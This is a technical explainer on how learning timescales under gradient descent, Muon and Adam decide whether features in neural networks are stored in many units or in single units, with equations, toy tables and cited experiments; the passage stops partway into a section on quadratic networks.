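# Distributed and localised features in trained neural networks: how the timescales of learning decide where a feature is stored

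## What distributed and localised features are, and the claim about timescales

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units that share a design and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A unit is a hidden neuron in a fully connected layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides over an image) in a convolutional layer, or an attention head in the attention layer of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A feature is a direction in the input, or a property of it, that the trained network detects and uses, such as a vertical edge in a picture or the fact that a text is in French.

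Two networks can detect the same feature equally well but store it differently. A feature is localised if a single unit stores it, so that deleting the unit removes the feature. It is distributed if many units, perhaps hundreds, each store a small part of it, so that deleting any one of them has little effect. The difference matters to people who prune networks, which means deleting units to make them smaller, and to those who inspect single units to find out what a network has learned.

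Both schemes had advocates long before deep learning. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) place Barlow's 1972 work on single neurons at one extreme and Hopfield's 1982 work on fully shared representations at the other. In 1986, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart set out the distributed scheme, in which concepts spread over many overlapping units. According to *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025), the classical discussion mostly treated the two schemes as incompatible.

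Gradient descent, the training procedure, determines whether a network's features end up distributed or localised, regardless of which scheme is better. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) argues that features become distributed if directions set by the data grow at different speeds early in training, and localised if individual units do.

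### The layer, and how it trains

Zhang and colleagues write the output of a layer with $H$ units as a sum:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,\varphi(x;u_i).$$

The incoming weights $u_i$ determine what unit $i$ responds to, $\varphi$ computes the response from the input and those weights, and the outgoing weights $v_i$ determine how the response affects the output. For a hidden neuron, $\varphi(x;u)=\sigma(u\cdot x)$ with an activation function $\sigma$ such as the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. An attention head fits the same form, with its key and query weights in $u_i$ and its value weights in $v_i$. In a deep network, $x$ is the output of the earlier layers, and later layers process the sum over units. Since $\varphi$ is the same for every unit, swapping two units does not change the network's output, and most of the theory relies on this symmetry.

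Training lowers a loss $L$, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. Gradient descent changes the weights $\theta$ in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In the limit of very small steps, it becomes gradient flow, the differential equation $\dot\theta=-\partial L/\partial\theta$. The theory starts this flow from small random weights, so the output is initially close to zero for every input.

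A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Near a saddle the gradient is tiny, so training slows and the loss curve shows a plateau. Once the weights move away in a downhill direction, the loss drops suddenly. Some networks pass near several saddles in a row, so plateaus and drops alternate, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Zhang and colleagues simulated six small architectures, from linear networks to a simplified form of attention. They found that training paused midway at a saddle where the network's function could be computed by a single unit, and then the loss dropped as the network reached a solution that needs two units.

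When weights start near zero, the timescale of a unit is the time it takes to grow to order one. A direction in the input also has a timescale, which is the time the components of all the units' incoming weights along that direction take to grow to order one. A timescale separation is a difference in timescales large enough that one unit, or one direction, is fully grown while the others are still near zero.

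### Spread, mixing and overlap

Discussions of where features sit often conflate three matters: how many units carry one feature, how many features one unit carries, and whether the directions of different features overlap. *Superposition* refers to the third, where features are stored along overlapping directions and a decoder can still read each one back. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, instead defines superposition as a feature spreading across several neurons and a neuron mixing several features, which covers the first two matters but not overlap.

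A small table of numbers keeps them apart. Let $a_{ij}$ be the strength with which unit $i$ carries feature $j$, so that an input with the features in amounts $f_1, f_2, \dots$ gives unit $i$ the value $\sum_j a_{ij}f_j$. Column $j$ of the table is the direction of feature $j$ in the layer, with one entry per unit. Row $i$ lists everything that unit $i$ carries. Then

$$\text{spread of feature } j=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_{ij}^2\big)^2}{\sum_i a_{ij}^4},\qquad \text{mixing in unit } i=\frac{\big(\sum_j a_{ij}^2\big)^2}{\sum_j a_{ij}^4}.$$

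Both are participation ratios, which work as effective counts. If $n$ entries are equally strong and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $n$. Entries of 1 and 0.1 give 1.02, so a faint trace of a feature in a second unit barely raises the ratio. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, prefers the ratio to a plain count of dimensions because it weights by strength in this way. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) computes such a ratio over recorded brain cells, much as the spread is computed over units.

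Physicists were already using the formula's reciprocal to distinguish localised from extended quantum states, and this earlier use makes the word "localised" easy to misread. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) computed the reciprocal over the *pixels* that feed one neuron. They call a neuron "localised" if it responds to a small patch of the image, whether or not other neurons carry the same feature. About half of the 100 hidden neurons in one of their networks became localised in this sense.

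Spread can also be measured in other ways. Jarvis and colleagues use an entropy over the hidden units, which is high when many units contribute. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) graded 10,000 visual features with the Hoyer score, which runs from 0 for a fully distributed feature to 1 for a feature in a single neuron. Some features scored near 1 and others were much more distributed, but a feature's complexity did not seem to determine its score. A wide spread does not make a feature weak. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a rare feature can leave only a slight trace in each of very many neurons and still be present in the activity of the layer as a whole.

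Four arrangements of two features over four units show how freely the three properties vary. Each cell below gives the strength of feature 1, then feature 2.

| | A: one unit per feature | B: two units per feature | C: everything mixed | D: one shared unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Unit 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
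| Unit 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Spread of each feature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Mixing in each active unit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine between the two directions | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In A, both features are localised and each active unit is monosemantic (it responds to only one feature). In B, the features are distributed, but the units are still monosemantic. This combination is easy to overlook because the terms "distributed" and "polysemantic" (responding to several unrelated features) often appear together.

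In C every unit is polysemantic. For feature 1 the spread is $(1+1+1+1)^2/4=4$, and for unit 1 the mixing is $(1+1)^2/2=2$. But the two columns are at right angles, since $1-1+1-1=0$, so both features are easy to read back. Adding all four units recovers feature 1, and adding units 1 and 3 and subtracting units 2 and 4 recovers feature 2. C therefore has no superposition, and its units are polysemantic only because the features don't line up with individual units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two neurons. Rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

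Something close to C occurs in trained networks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks and tested whether each of two tasks could be knocked out while sparing the other. In networks with the tanh activation function, deleting the units most specific to each of two unrelated tasks gave a separation score of 0.00, while deleting directions after a suitable rotation of the axes gave 0.37. The experiment concerns whole tasks, which are coarser than features, but it shows how much one can miss by inspecting only single units.

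D is the reverse case. Each feature is as localised as it could be, and the one active unit is polysemantic. That unit receives $f_1-f_2$. Suppose the features are all-or-nothing and each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. A readout that takes positive values as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2 then fails only when both are present. Shi and colleagues calculate that this readout recovers a share $1-p/(1-p)$ of the variance of each feature, about 95 per cent at $p=0.05$, while the best linear readout recovers at most half. If the −1 in the table were +1, the unit would give the same value for either feature alone and no readout could tell them apart. Spread and mixing would be unchanged, so these two ratios don't measure whether a feature can be recovered.

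D also bears on whether superposition is a kind of distributed representation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's study of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes it as one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a counterexample in which each of a hundred neurons represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, and the context, stored elsewhere, determines which is meant. Each feature occupies only one neuron. The same paper reserves "superposition" for layers with more features than dimensions. D would not count under this stricter definition, because its four units have enough room for two features. With five features in four units, at least one unit has to mix features, and some of the features' directions have to overlap. None of the four arrangements above has such a shortage of dimensions, but the toy autoencoders discussed later show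 how training responds to one.

### Four ways for a wide network to act as a narrow one

The effective width of a network is the smallest number of units the same architecture needs to compute the same function. A layer of a hundred units can have an effective width of one. Zhang and colleagues describe four patterns in the weights that make the effective width smaller than the actual width. They are easiest to see by adding a second unit to a one-unit network without changing its function. The one-unit network has weights $u^*$ and $v^*$ and has stopped learning because its gradient is zero.

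The new unit can copy $u^*$ and share the outgoing weight $v^*$ with the original unit, so that $v_1=(1-\gamma)v^*$ and $v_2=\gamma v^*$ for any number $\gamma$. This works for any $\varphi$, so every architecture allows duplicated units.

Or it can be silent, with zero outgoing weight and incoming weights that make its response zero for every input. Linear, ReLU, tanh and quadratic neurons can be silent because their response is always zero when $u=0$. Sigmoid neurons and ordinary softmax attention heads cannot be silent in this sense. A sigmoid neuron returns one half at $u=0$ and never reaches zero, and an attention head with zero key and query weights outputs the average of its inputs.

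For proportional units, $u_2=\gamma_u u^*$ and $v_2=\gamma_v v^*$, while $v_1$ shrinks to $(1-\gamma_u\gamma_v)v^*$. The two contributions add up to the original one only if scaling the incoming weights scales the response by the same factor, $\varphi(x;\alpha u)=\alpha\,\varphi(x;u)$. Linear units satisfy this for every $\alpha$, and ReLU units for $\alpha\ge 0$. The construction fails for quadratic neurons because doubling their incoming weights quadruples their response.

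Finally, in a layer that already has several units, a new unit's incoming weights can be any linear combination of the existing units' incoming weights, with the outgoing weights adjusted to cancel the new unit's effect. Such linearly dependent units are possible only if $\varphi$ is linear in $u$.

| Type of unit | Duplicated | Silent | Proportional | Linearly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid neuron, softmax attention head | yes | no | no | no |
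| Tanh neuron, quadratic neuron, linear attention head | yes | yes | no | no |
| ReLU neuron | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear neuron, linear kernel | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Theorem 1 states that the enlarged network has zero gradient in all four cases. Every fixed point of a small network therefore reappears as an embedded fixed point in every wider network of the same design. Fukumizu and Amari discovered the duplicated and silent versions for fully connected networks in 2000. Zhang and colleagues added the other two and extended the scheme to convolution and attention. The best solution for a one-unit network is usually a poor one for a fifty-unit network, where the embedded point is either a saddle or a local minimum. Earlier work guarantees that it is a saddle in deep linear networks and, under mild conditions, in other architectures.

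A resting point matters to training only if the weights come near it, and for that a second result is needed. Under gradient flow, unit $i$ obeys

$$\dot v_i=-\big\langle \varphi(x;u_i)\,g(x)\big\rangle,\qquad \dot u_i=-\Big\langle \big(v_i\cdot g(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial \varphi(x;u_i)}{\partial u_i}\Big\rangle,$$

where the brackets average over the training examples and $g(x)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the sum that the layer computes. The other units enter only through $g$, and $g$ is the same for all of them. Two units with identical weights therefore receive identical gradients and remain identical for good. A silent unit receives none at all, because $\varphi=0$ removes the first expression and $v_i=0$ the second. (Zero outgoing weight alone would not be enough: a unit that still responded to the input would soon acquire some.) If one ReLU unit is $\gamma$ times another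 in all its weights, then its response and its outgoing weights are $\gamma$ times as large while the slope of $\varphi$ is unchanged, so both gradients are $\gamma$ times as large and the proportion holds. For linear units the same reasoning preserves any linear relation. It breaks down for quadratic neurons, where a unit twice the size of its neighbour receives four times the gradient and pulls away.

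By Theorem 3, each of the four patterns defines an invariant manifold, a set of weights that the flow never leaves, provided that the relation holds for both incoming and outgoing weights. Each independent relation reduces the effective width by one. For example, if the first two of four units are identical and so are the last two, two units could compute the same function. One can merge two proportional units by deleting the unit whose weights are $\gamma$ times the other's and multiplying the remaining unit's outgoing weights by $1+\gamma^2$.

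Together, the fixed points and manifolds allow training to proceed in stages. If a network at a saddle of effective width $h$ is perturbed so that exactly one relation breaks, it moves onto a manifold of effective width $h+1$. If the flow then settles, it does so at a fixed point on that manifold, typically the next saddle. Ordinary training does not perturb the network this precisely. Small random weights satisfy none of the relations exactly, and the network stays close to a manifold only if the weights grow much faster in a few directions, or in a few units, than in the rest.

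### From weight patterns to features

The pattern the weights follow depends on whether learning speed differs between input directions or between units. The incoming weights form a table with one row per unit and one column per input direction, and every entry starts close to zero. If the directions differ in speed, the fastest column grows while the others stay near zero. Every unit then points along the same direction, some strongly and some weakly, which is the proportional pattern. If the units differ in speed, one row grows while the rest stay near zero, which is the silent pattern. The effective width is one in both cases, but all the units carry the learned direction in the proportional pattern, and only one does in the silent pattern. In linear networks, the speeds of the directions come from correlations in the data. In quadratic networks and linear attention, the speeds of the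 units come from differences in their random initial weights.

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues state this result in terms of weights. Separation due to the data leads to low-rank weights, whose rows lie along few directions, and separation due to initialisation leads to sparse weights, with few active rows. They connect weights to features in one short paragraph of Appendix C, where they assign the silent pattern to networks with "localized or monosemantic features" and the other three to networks with "distributed, nonlocal, or polysemantic features". They add that separation between directions produces distributed features and separation between units produces localised ones. They present this connection as a remark that may interest researchers working on representations and on pruning, and give no theorem or experiment specific to it.

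The remark is well supported as a claim about spread. When only $k$ units are active, no feature can have a spread above $k$, and when all the units line up along one direction, that feature occupies all of them. The claim is therefore as reliable as the analysis of the weights it rests on. That analysis is solid for fixed points and manifolds, which the paper treats at any depth. For growth, it covers two-layer networks, and it is most rigorous for the early phase and relies partly on heuristic arguments and simulations for the later stages. According to the paper, a proof for the whole course of training exists only for diagonal linear networks, a very restricted model.

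The words "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" describe mixing rather than spread. If all the active units in a ReLU layer have proportional weights, the one learned feature has a large spread, but each unit carries only that feature, so the mixing is one and no unit is polysemantic. This is a wider version of one half of arrangement B. Linear networks reach arrangement C once two directions have grown, because a typical unit then has a component along both. In the silent pattern, the single active unit may point along a direction that combines two properties an observer would name separately. It would then be localised and polysemantic, as in D.

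The paper also contains no measurement that could settle the question. Zhang and colleagues analyse the equations and plot the weights of small networks as dots in a plane, which is not enough to test for polysemanticity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a neuron polysemantic if inputs for two distinct concepts both drive it strongly and if interventions on those activations change the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. The weight plots include no named concepts or interventions.

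Two details narrow the claim further. First, the duplicated pattern is one of the three distributed patterns, but training in the paper never visited saddles of that type, so the relevant contrast is between silent units and proportional or linearly dependent ones. Second, the units in a linear network have no nonlinearity, so rotating the whole set of hidden units and undoing the rotation in the outgoing weights gives the same function with its features spread differently across the units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* observes that distributed features and polysemantic units are to be expected when nothing ties features to the axes of the units. Some of what the theory derives for linear networks is therefore unsurprising, but it adds an account of which direction grows, when it grows, and how completely the others lag behind.

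## Two-layer linear networks: features spread over all units

In a two-layer linear network the hidden units have no activation function, so unit $i$ computes $u_i\cdot z$, where $z$ is the input or some fixed function of it. The network multiplies $z$ by a single matrix, $W=\sum_i v_iu_i^\top$, so it can compute only what a network without hidden units could. Its training is still nonlinear, because the loss depends on products of weights, but it is simple enough to analyse by hand. Linear convolutional layers behave in much the same way.

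### Growth from small weights

If the loss is the squared error, gradient flow changes the weights of unit $i$ according to

$$\dot v_i=(\Sigma_{yz}-W\Sigma_{zz})\,u_i,\qquad \dot u_i=(\Sigma_{yz}-W\Sigma_{zz})^\top v_i .$$

Here $\Sigma_{yz}$ is the average of $yz^\top$ over the training examples, with $y$ the target, so it contains the correlation of every output with every input. $\Sigma_{zz}$ contains the correlations among the inputs. The bracket is the part of the input-output correlation that the network has yet to learn. As long as all weights are of some small size $\varepsilon$, $W$ is of size $\varepsilon^2$ and one can drop it:

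$$\dot v_i=\Sigma_{yz}\,u_i,\qquad \dot u_i=\Sigma_{yz}^\top v_i .$$

The units affect each other only through $W$, so for now each of them grows as if it were alone.

A singular value decomposition, $\Sigma_{yz}=\sum_k s_k\,q_kr_k^\top$, splits the correlation into separate channels. Channel $k$ links an input direction $r_k$ to an output direction $q_k$, and its singular value $s_k$ measures how strongly the data link them. The $r_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $q_k$. Write $a_{ik}=u_i\cdot r_k$ for the component of unit $i$'s incoming weights along $r_k$, and $b_{ik}=v_i\cdot q_k$ for the matching outgoing component. If the features are the directions $r_k$, then $a_{ik}$ is the strength with which unit $i$ carries feature $k$, as in the tables of the previous section. The two components obey

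$$\dot a_{ik}=s_k\,b_{ik},\qquad \dot b_{ik}=s_k\,a_{ik}.$$

Their sum grows as $e^{s_kt}$ and their difference shrinks as $e^{-s_kt}$. After a short while only the growing part matters, and

$$a_{ik}(t)\approx c_{ik}\,e^{s_kt},\qquad c_{ik}=\tfrac12\big(r_k\cdot u_i(0)+q_k\cdot v_i(0)\big).$$

The data determine the growth rate $s_k$, which is the same for every unit. The units differ only in their random starting shares $c_{ik}$, so a unit that starts with twice the share of another is still twice as strong once the direction has grown.

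Theorem 4 of Zhang and colleagues turns the difference in speeds into a statement about sizes. The strongest direction grows from $\varepsilon$ to order one in a time $T=\frac{1}{s_1}\ln\frac1\varepsilon$. By then the next direction has reached

$$\varepsilon\,e^{s_2T}=\varepsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}.$$

The result holds with probability one for independent Gaussian initial weights. If several directions share the largest singular value, they grow together, and $s_2$ denotes the next largest distinct singular value.

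The degree of separation depends heavily on the ratio of the singular values. Zhang and colleagues start their linear networks at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. With $s_2/s_1=0.5$, the second direction is at about $10^{-3}$ when the first has fully grown, so the two are clearly separated. With $s_2/s_1=0.9$, it is already at about 0.25, and the separation fails. Reducing the initial weights improves the separation only slowly. At a ratio of 0.9, the weights would have to start at $10^{-30}$ to bring the second direction back down to $10^{-3}$.

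Once the first direction has grown, $W$ is large enough to cancel the part of $\Sigma_{yz}$ that the network has learned, and the loss levels off near a saddle of effective width one. Around that saddle the weights again follow linear equations of the same form, with the learned part removed from $\Sigma_{yz}$, so the strongest remaining direction now grows fastest. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the weights already lie along the singular directions, the full course of training has an exact solution, given in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026). The strength $\sigma_k$ of channel $k$ in $W$ obeys $\dot\sigma_k=2\sigma_k(s_k-\sigma_k)$, which gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at $s_k$ after a time proportional to $1/s_k$. For correlated inputs the later stages are less certain. A network with $D$ channels has $\binom{D}{r}$ different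 saddles of effective width $r$, and predicting which one training will approach is an open problem.

The early alignment of weights with data directions was known before Theorem 4. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training of deep linear networks in 2014 by assuming that the initial weights already lie along the singular directions. In 2022 Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that small random weights align with these directions during training, at least in two-layer networks with a single output. They named the effect silent alignment, since the weights align while they are still so small that the loss has barely changed. Theorem 4 extends the result to several outputs.

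### Two digits, two directions

Zhang and colleagues also tried the theory on real images. They trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart, with images from the MNIST collection and initial weights of about $10^{-6}$. The loss fell in two abrupt drops with a plateau between them. With each drop, one more singular value of the $1000\times784$ table of incoming weights grew, and the third stayed close to zero. For the linear network, they also computed from the images the singular value that should govern each plateau:

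| Digit pair | 0/1 | 0/8 | 5/7 | 3/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plateau | 4.20 | 5.21 | 4.13 | 4.62 |
| Second plateau | 3.90 | 5.21 | 3.26 | 1.38 |

A small value means slow growth and a long plateau. Digits 3 and 5 look alike, and the network stayed on the second plateau for longer than it did with 0 and 1. If we take the two values for each pair as $s_1$ and $s_2$ in Theorem 4, then when the first direction has grown, the second should be at about 0.4 for 0/1 and about $6\times10^{-5}$ for 3/5. This estimate is rough because the lower row describes the correlation left over after one direction has been learned, and its entries need not equal $s_2$. The pair 0/8 is harder to interpret, since two directions that grew equally fast would leave no plateau between them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the values approximately match the plateau lengths.

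The experiment supports the account of order and timing. It does not directly show where the features are stored, because the singular values of the weight table show how many directions are in use, and each direction could involve one of the 1,000 units or all of them.

### Why every unit takes part

The equations do determine how many units carry a direction. The strengths of feature $k$ across the units are $c_{1k},\dots,c_{Hk}$ times a common factor, and that factor cancels in the participation ratio. With Gaussian initial weights the shares are Gaussian too, and the average fourth power of a Gaussian variable with mean zero is three times the square of its variance $m$. Hence

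$$\text{spread of feature }k=\frac{\big(\sum_i c_{ik}^2\big)^2}{\sum_i c_{ik}^4}\approx\frac{(Hm)^2}{3Hm^2}=\frac H3 .$$

The spread is roughly 17 in a layer of 50 units, and it should be about 333 in the digit networks with linear units. It stays below $H$ only because the units have unequal shares, and hardly any unit has a share of exactly zero.

The equations in Zhang and colleagues' paper suggest that features are distributed because the hidden units can be rotated without changing the network's function, as the previous section mentioned. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute distributed features to the separation between directions. The incoming weights form a matrix $U$ with one row per unit, and the outgoing weights form a matrix $V$ with one column per unit, so that $W=VU$. A rotation $Q$ of the $H$-dimensional space of units replaces $U$ by $QU$ and $V$ by $VQ^\top$. The loss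 stays the same, and the gradient rotates along with the weights. Two runs whose starting weights differ by a rotation therefore differ by that same rotation throughout training.

Independent Gaussian weights of equal variance have no preferred direction either, so a rotated start is exactly as probable as the original. The vector of a feature's strengths, with one entry per unit, is therefore equally likely to point in any direction at every stage of training. A random direction in a high-dimensional space almost always involves a large share of the axes, and its spread is again about $H/3$.

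This argument doesn't depend on the singular values or on the initial weights being small. If all the singular values are equal, the network learns every direction at the same speed and goes from effective width zero to full width in one drop, as Zhang and colleagues saw in simulations. Every feature still has a spread of about $H/3$, so distributed features do not require directions to be learned at different speeds.

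Separated timescales are also not sufficient to spread features over all units. A network can start with small weights along $r_1$ and $q_1$ in unit 1, small weights along $r_2$ and $q_2$ in unit 2, and zero weights in all other units. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, each direction then grows in its own unit at its own speed. Both features stay perfectly localised, however far apart their timescales are. The separation determines the order in which the network learns the directions, while the rotation symmetry of the training rule and initial weights together determines how many units carry each one. This is a deduction from the equations. Zhang and colleagues do not make it, and they report no measurement of spread that could test it.

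Separation between the singular values affects mixing only temporarily. The measure of mixing starts at one and rises to an average of 1.4 once two directions of equal strength have grown. With equal singular values, the units are mixed from the beginning because there is no stage at which only one direction is present.

Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that ordinary gradient descent preserves this symmetry even with finite steps. This holds with or without momentum, which adds a decaying average of past gradients to each step. Plain deep linear networks have a separate rotation symmetry for each hidden layer, so the same reasoning applies to every layer.

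### Mixed units without superposition

After training, a typical unit in a linear network responds to several features. One might expect the directions of those features in the hidden layer to overlap as well, but a conservation law prevents this. Under gradient flow $UU^\top$ and $V^\top V$ change at the same rate, so their difference keeps its initial value, which is of order $\varepsilon^2$. For small initial weights the two layers are therefore *balanced*, with $UU^\top\approx V^\top V$, and

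$$W^\top W=U^\top V^\top V\,U\approx U^\top UU^\top U=(U^\top U)^2 .$$

An input along $r_k$ produces the pattern $Ur_k$ in the hidden layer, and the overlap of two such patterns is $r_j^\top U^\top U r_k$. If the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, training ends at $W=\Sigma_{yz}$. The $r_k$ are then the eigenvectors of both $W^\top W$, with eigenvalues $s_k^2$, and $U^\top U$, with eigenvalues $s_k$. The patterns for two different features therefore have zero overlap, and the pattern for feature $k$ has length $\sqrt{s_k}$.

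This is arrangement C from the previous section on a larger scale. The random starting shares alone would not put the patterns at right angles. In a layer of 50 units, the cosine between two random patterns typically has a magnitude of about 0.14, and training removes this overlap as it fits the targets. For correlated inputs, the right angles hold between the singular directions of the network's learned matrix, which may differ from those of $\Sigma_{yz}$.

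### Muon: equal speeds, same symmetry

Practitioners rarely train with plain gradient descent. They use an optimiser, a rule that transforms the gradient before each step. Two popular optimisers let us examine the parts of the argument above separately. Muon, the more recent of the two, sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to one, so that weak directions receive steps as large as strong ones.

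Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which computes the singular values exactly and leaves out momentum. In a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs and aligned weights, the strength of every channel follows the same curve until it reaches its target,

$$\sigma_k(t)=\min(t^2,\,s_k).$$

The time to learn a channel is thus proportional to $\sqrt{s_k}$, rather than to $1/s_k$ as under gradient flow. If two channels have singular values 4 and 1, gradient flow learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker one, whereas the spectral version takes twice as long to learn the stronger channel as the weaker one. Training no longer passes near the saddles, and the sequence of plateaus disappears.

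Muon removes the separation between directions but keeps the rotation symmetry. Rotating the hidden units rotates the gradient without changing its singular values, so it also rotates Muon's step. Singh proves that this also holds for the approximate calculation Muon uses in practice. If the deduction above is right, a linear network trained with Muon from Gaussian weights should spread each feature over about $H/3$ units, as it would under gradient descent. In a simulation by Dragutinović and colleagues with 100 hidden neurons, the incoming weights grew along both data directions at once until the weaker direction reached its target, then only along the stronger one. This is consistent with the prediction, though they did not compute the spread.

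Muon changes the number of directions that a network uses. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input sources, seven output destinations and a shared $64\times64$ hidden layer. Every pairing of source and destination had the same task, which was to turn four numbers into four fixed vectors, but each source encoded the numbers differently. Training included only two destinations per source. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, found a solution of approximate rank four that also worked for the pairings left out of training. Spectral gradient descent fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the others, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. SGD found the shared structure because its solution grew one direction at a time.

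In larger networks, Muon's effect on rank varies with the task. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) found that in a small language model, Muon preserved the stable rank, a soft count of the directions in use, while the stable rank collapsed under AdamW, a variant of Adam. In a small image model, AdamW caused no such collapse and did better than Muon. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) links Muon's advantages to a higher effective rank in the hidden states. None of these findings shows that Muon moves features into fewer or more units.

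Attention heads may be different, since in linear attention the heads grow at different speeds under gradient flow. Dragutinović and colleagues show that spectral gradient descent grows all the heads at the same rate. Their proof gives each head its own data direction from the start, so it doesn't show whether a feature would otherwise end up in one head or in several. They also trained a two-layer transformer, with two softmax heads per layer, to continue sequences of numbers that step around a cycle. Muon's solution used the two heads more equally than SGD's, which relied more on one of them. This is a single small experiment, but it suggests that equalising growth speeds can change how a feature is spread in architectures without the rotation symmetry.

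### Adam: an optimiser that depends on the axes

Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. Because Adam squares each weight's gradient separately, rotating the hidden units and then applying Adam gives a different result from applying Adam and then rotating. The order makes no difference only for transformations that reorder the units or flip their signs. Adam therefore treats the directions of individual hidden units differently from all other directions in the hidden layer.

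Singh measured the consequences by recovering a $40\times40$ matrix of rank three from too few measurements to determine it, a problem equivalent to training a two-layer linear network. Nine optimisers fitted the measurements almost perfectly but found different matrices. The four that respect the rotation (gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a modified Adam with one step size for all weights) came closer to the true matrix than the five that do not. Adam's solution had a relative error of 0.570 and an effective rank of 14.5, compared with 0.201 and 5.4 for the modified Adam.

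Singh separates two causes of Adam's disadvantage using a third version of Adam. This version shares a step size across the hidden units but keeps different step sizes for different inputs and outputs, which restores the symmetry while still boosting weak directions. Its error was 0.461, so the broken symmetry accounts for about 30 per cent of the disadvantage. Most of the rest comes from the uneven step sizes, which let weak directions catch up with strong ones and so make the order of learning less distinct.

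These measurements describe the matrix that the network learns, but they do not show which units carry its features. The broken symmetry makes it possible for Adam to favour single units, but it can equally lead Adam to spread features more evenly. On its first step, Adam moves every weight up or down by almost the same amount, because it divides each gradient by its own size. If a linear network with one output kept training this way with tiny steps, then after a brief adjustment all its units would grow at the same speed and carry the learned direction with equal strength. The spread would then be close to $H$, three times its value under gradient flow. This too is a deduction, for a simplified form of Adam, and it shows that training can depend on the axes without localising features.

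The best evidence that Adam favours particular axes comes from transformers. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared vector, the residual stream. In an idealised transformer, as in the hidden layer of a linear network, this vector can be rotated without changing the output if the surrounding weights are adjusted to compensate. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that two transformers related by such a rotation give identical outputs throughout training with SGD if they see the same data in the same order, but not with Adam. No coordinate of the residual stream should therefore matter more than any other direction unless the optimiser favours it.

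In trained models, some coordinates do matter more than others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to the way Adam rescales each coordinate separately. They reached this explanation by elimination, after confidently ruling out layer normalisation (a step that rescales the activations) and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Caples and Neuhaus, in a post on the forum LessWrong, tested it directly by training a language model of 12 million parameters with SGD instead of Adam, and the special coordinates did not appear.

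Singh's experiments with pairs of transformers show the same thing inside attention heads. The two transformers in a pair start out computing the same function, but Singh rotates the query and key weights within each head of one of them. When trained with SGD to add numbers modulo 47, the two stayed equivalent up to rounding error. With Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56 per cent.

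Adam also seems to benefit from the axes it singles out. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that Adam trained transformers worse when they randomly rotated the space of weights. They saw this in a language model with 124 million parameters and an image transformer with 22 million. Rotating all the weights together did more harm than rotating each layer separately. ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, were less sensitive to rotation.

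A few coordinates with unusually large values make the axes special, but they do not show that each feature has its own coordinate. A coordinate of the residual stream is also not a hidden unit with its own incoming and outgoing weights. Caples writes that Adam "somehow" causes features to align with the coordinates, and leaves the mechanism open. Caples also guesses that the alignment would persist if training began with Adam and later switched to SGD, because SGD treats all directions alike and so would not move features off the axes. The same holds for the linear network, where a feature ends up spread over many units under gradient flow only because the random initial weights already spread it.

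## Quadratic networks and linear attention: one unit at a time

Linear units keep their relative sizes as they grow along a data direction. If a unit's response is quadratic in its own incoming weights, its growth rate rises with its size. A unit that starts slightly ahead can then finish growing while the rest have barely grown.

### Growth that speeds itself up

Zhang and colleagues write a layer of such units with a single output as

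$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,u_i^\top Z(x)\,u_i ,$$

where the matrix $Z(x)$ depends only on the input. With $Z(x)=xx^\top$, each unit squares $u_i\cdot x$, and the layer is a quadratic network. While all the weights are small, the network's output is negligible, and gradient flow on the squared error becomes

$$\dot v_i=u_i^\top\Sigma_{yZ}\,u_i,\qquad \dot u_i=2v_i\,\Sigma_{yZ}\,u_i .$$

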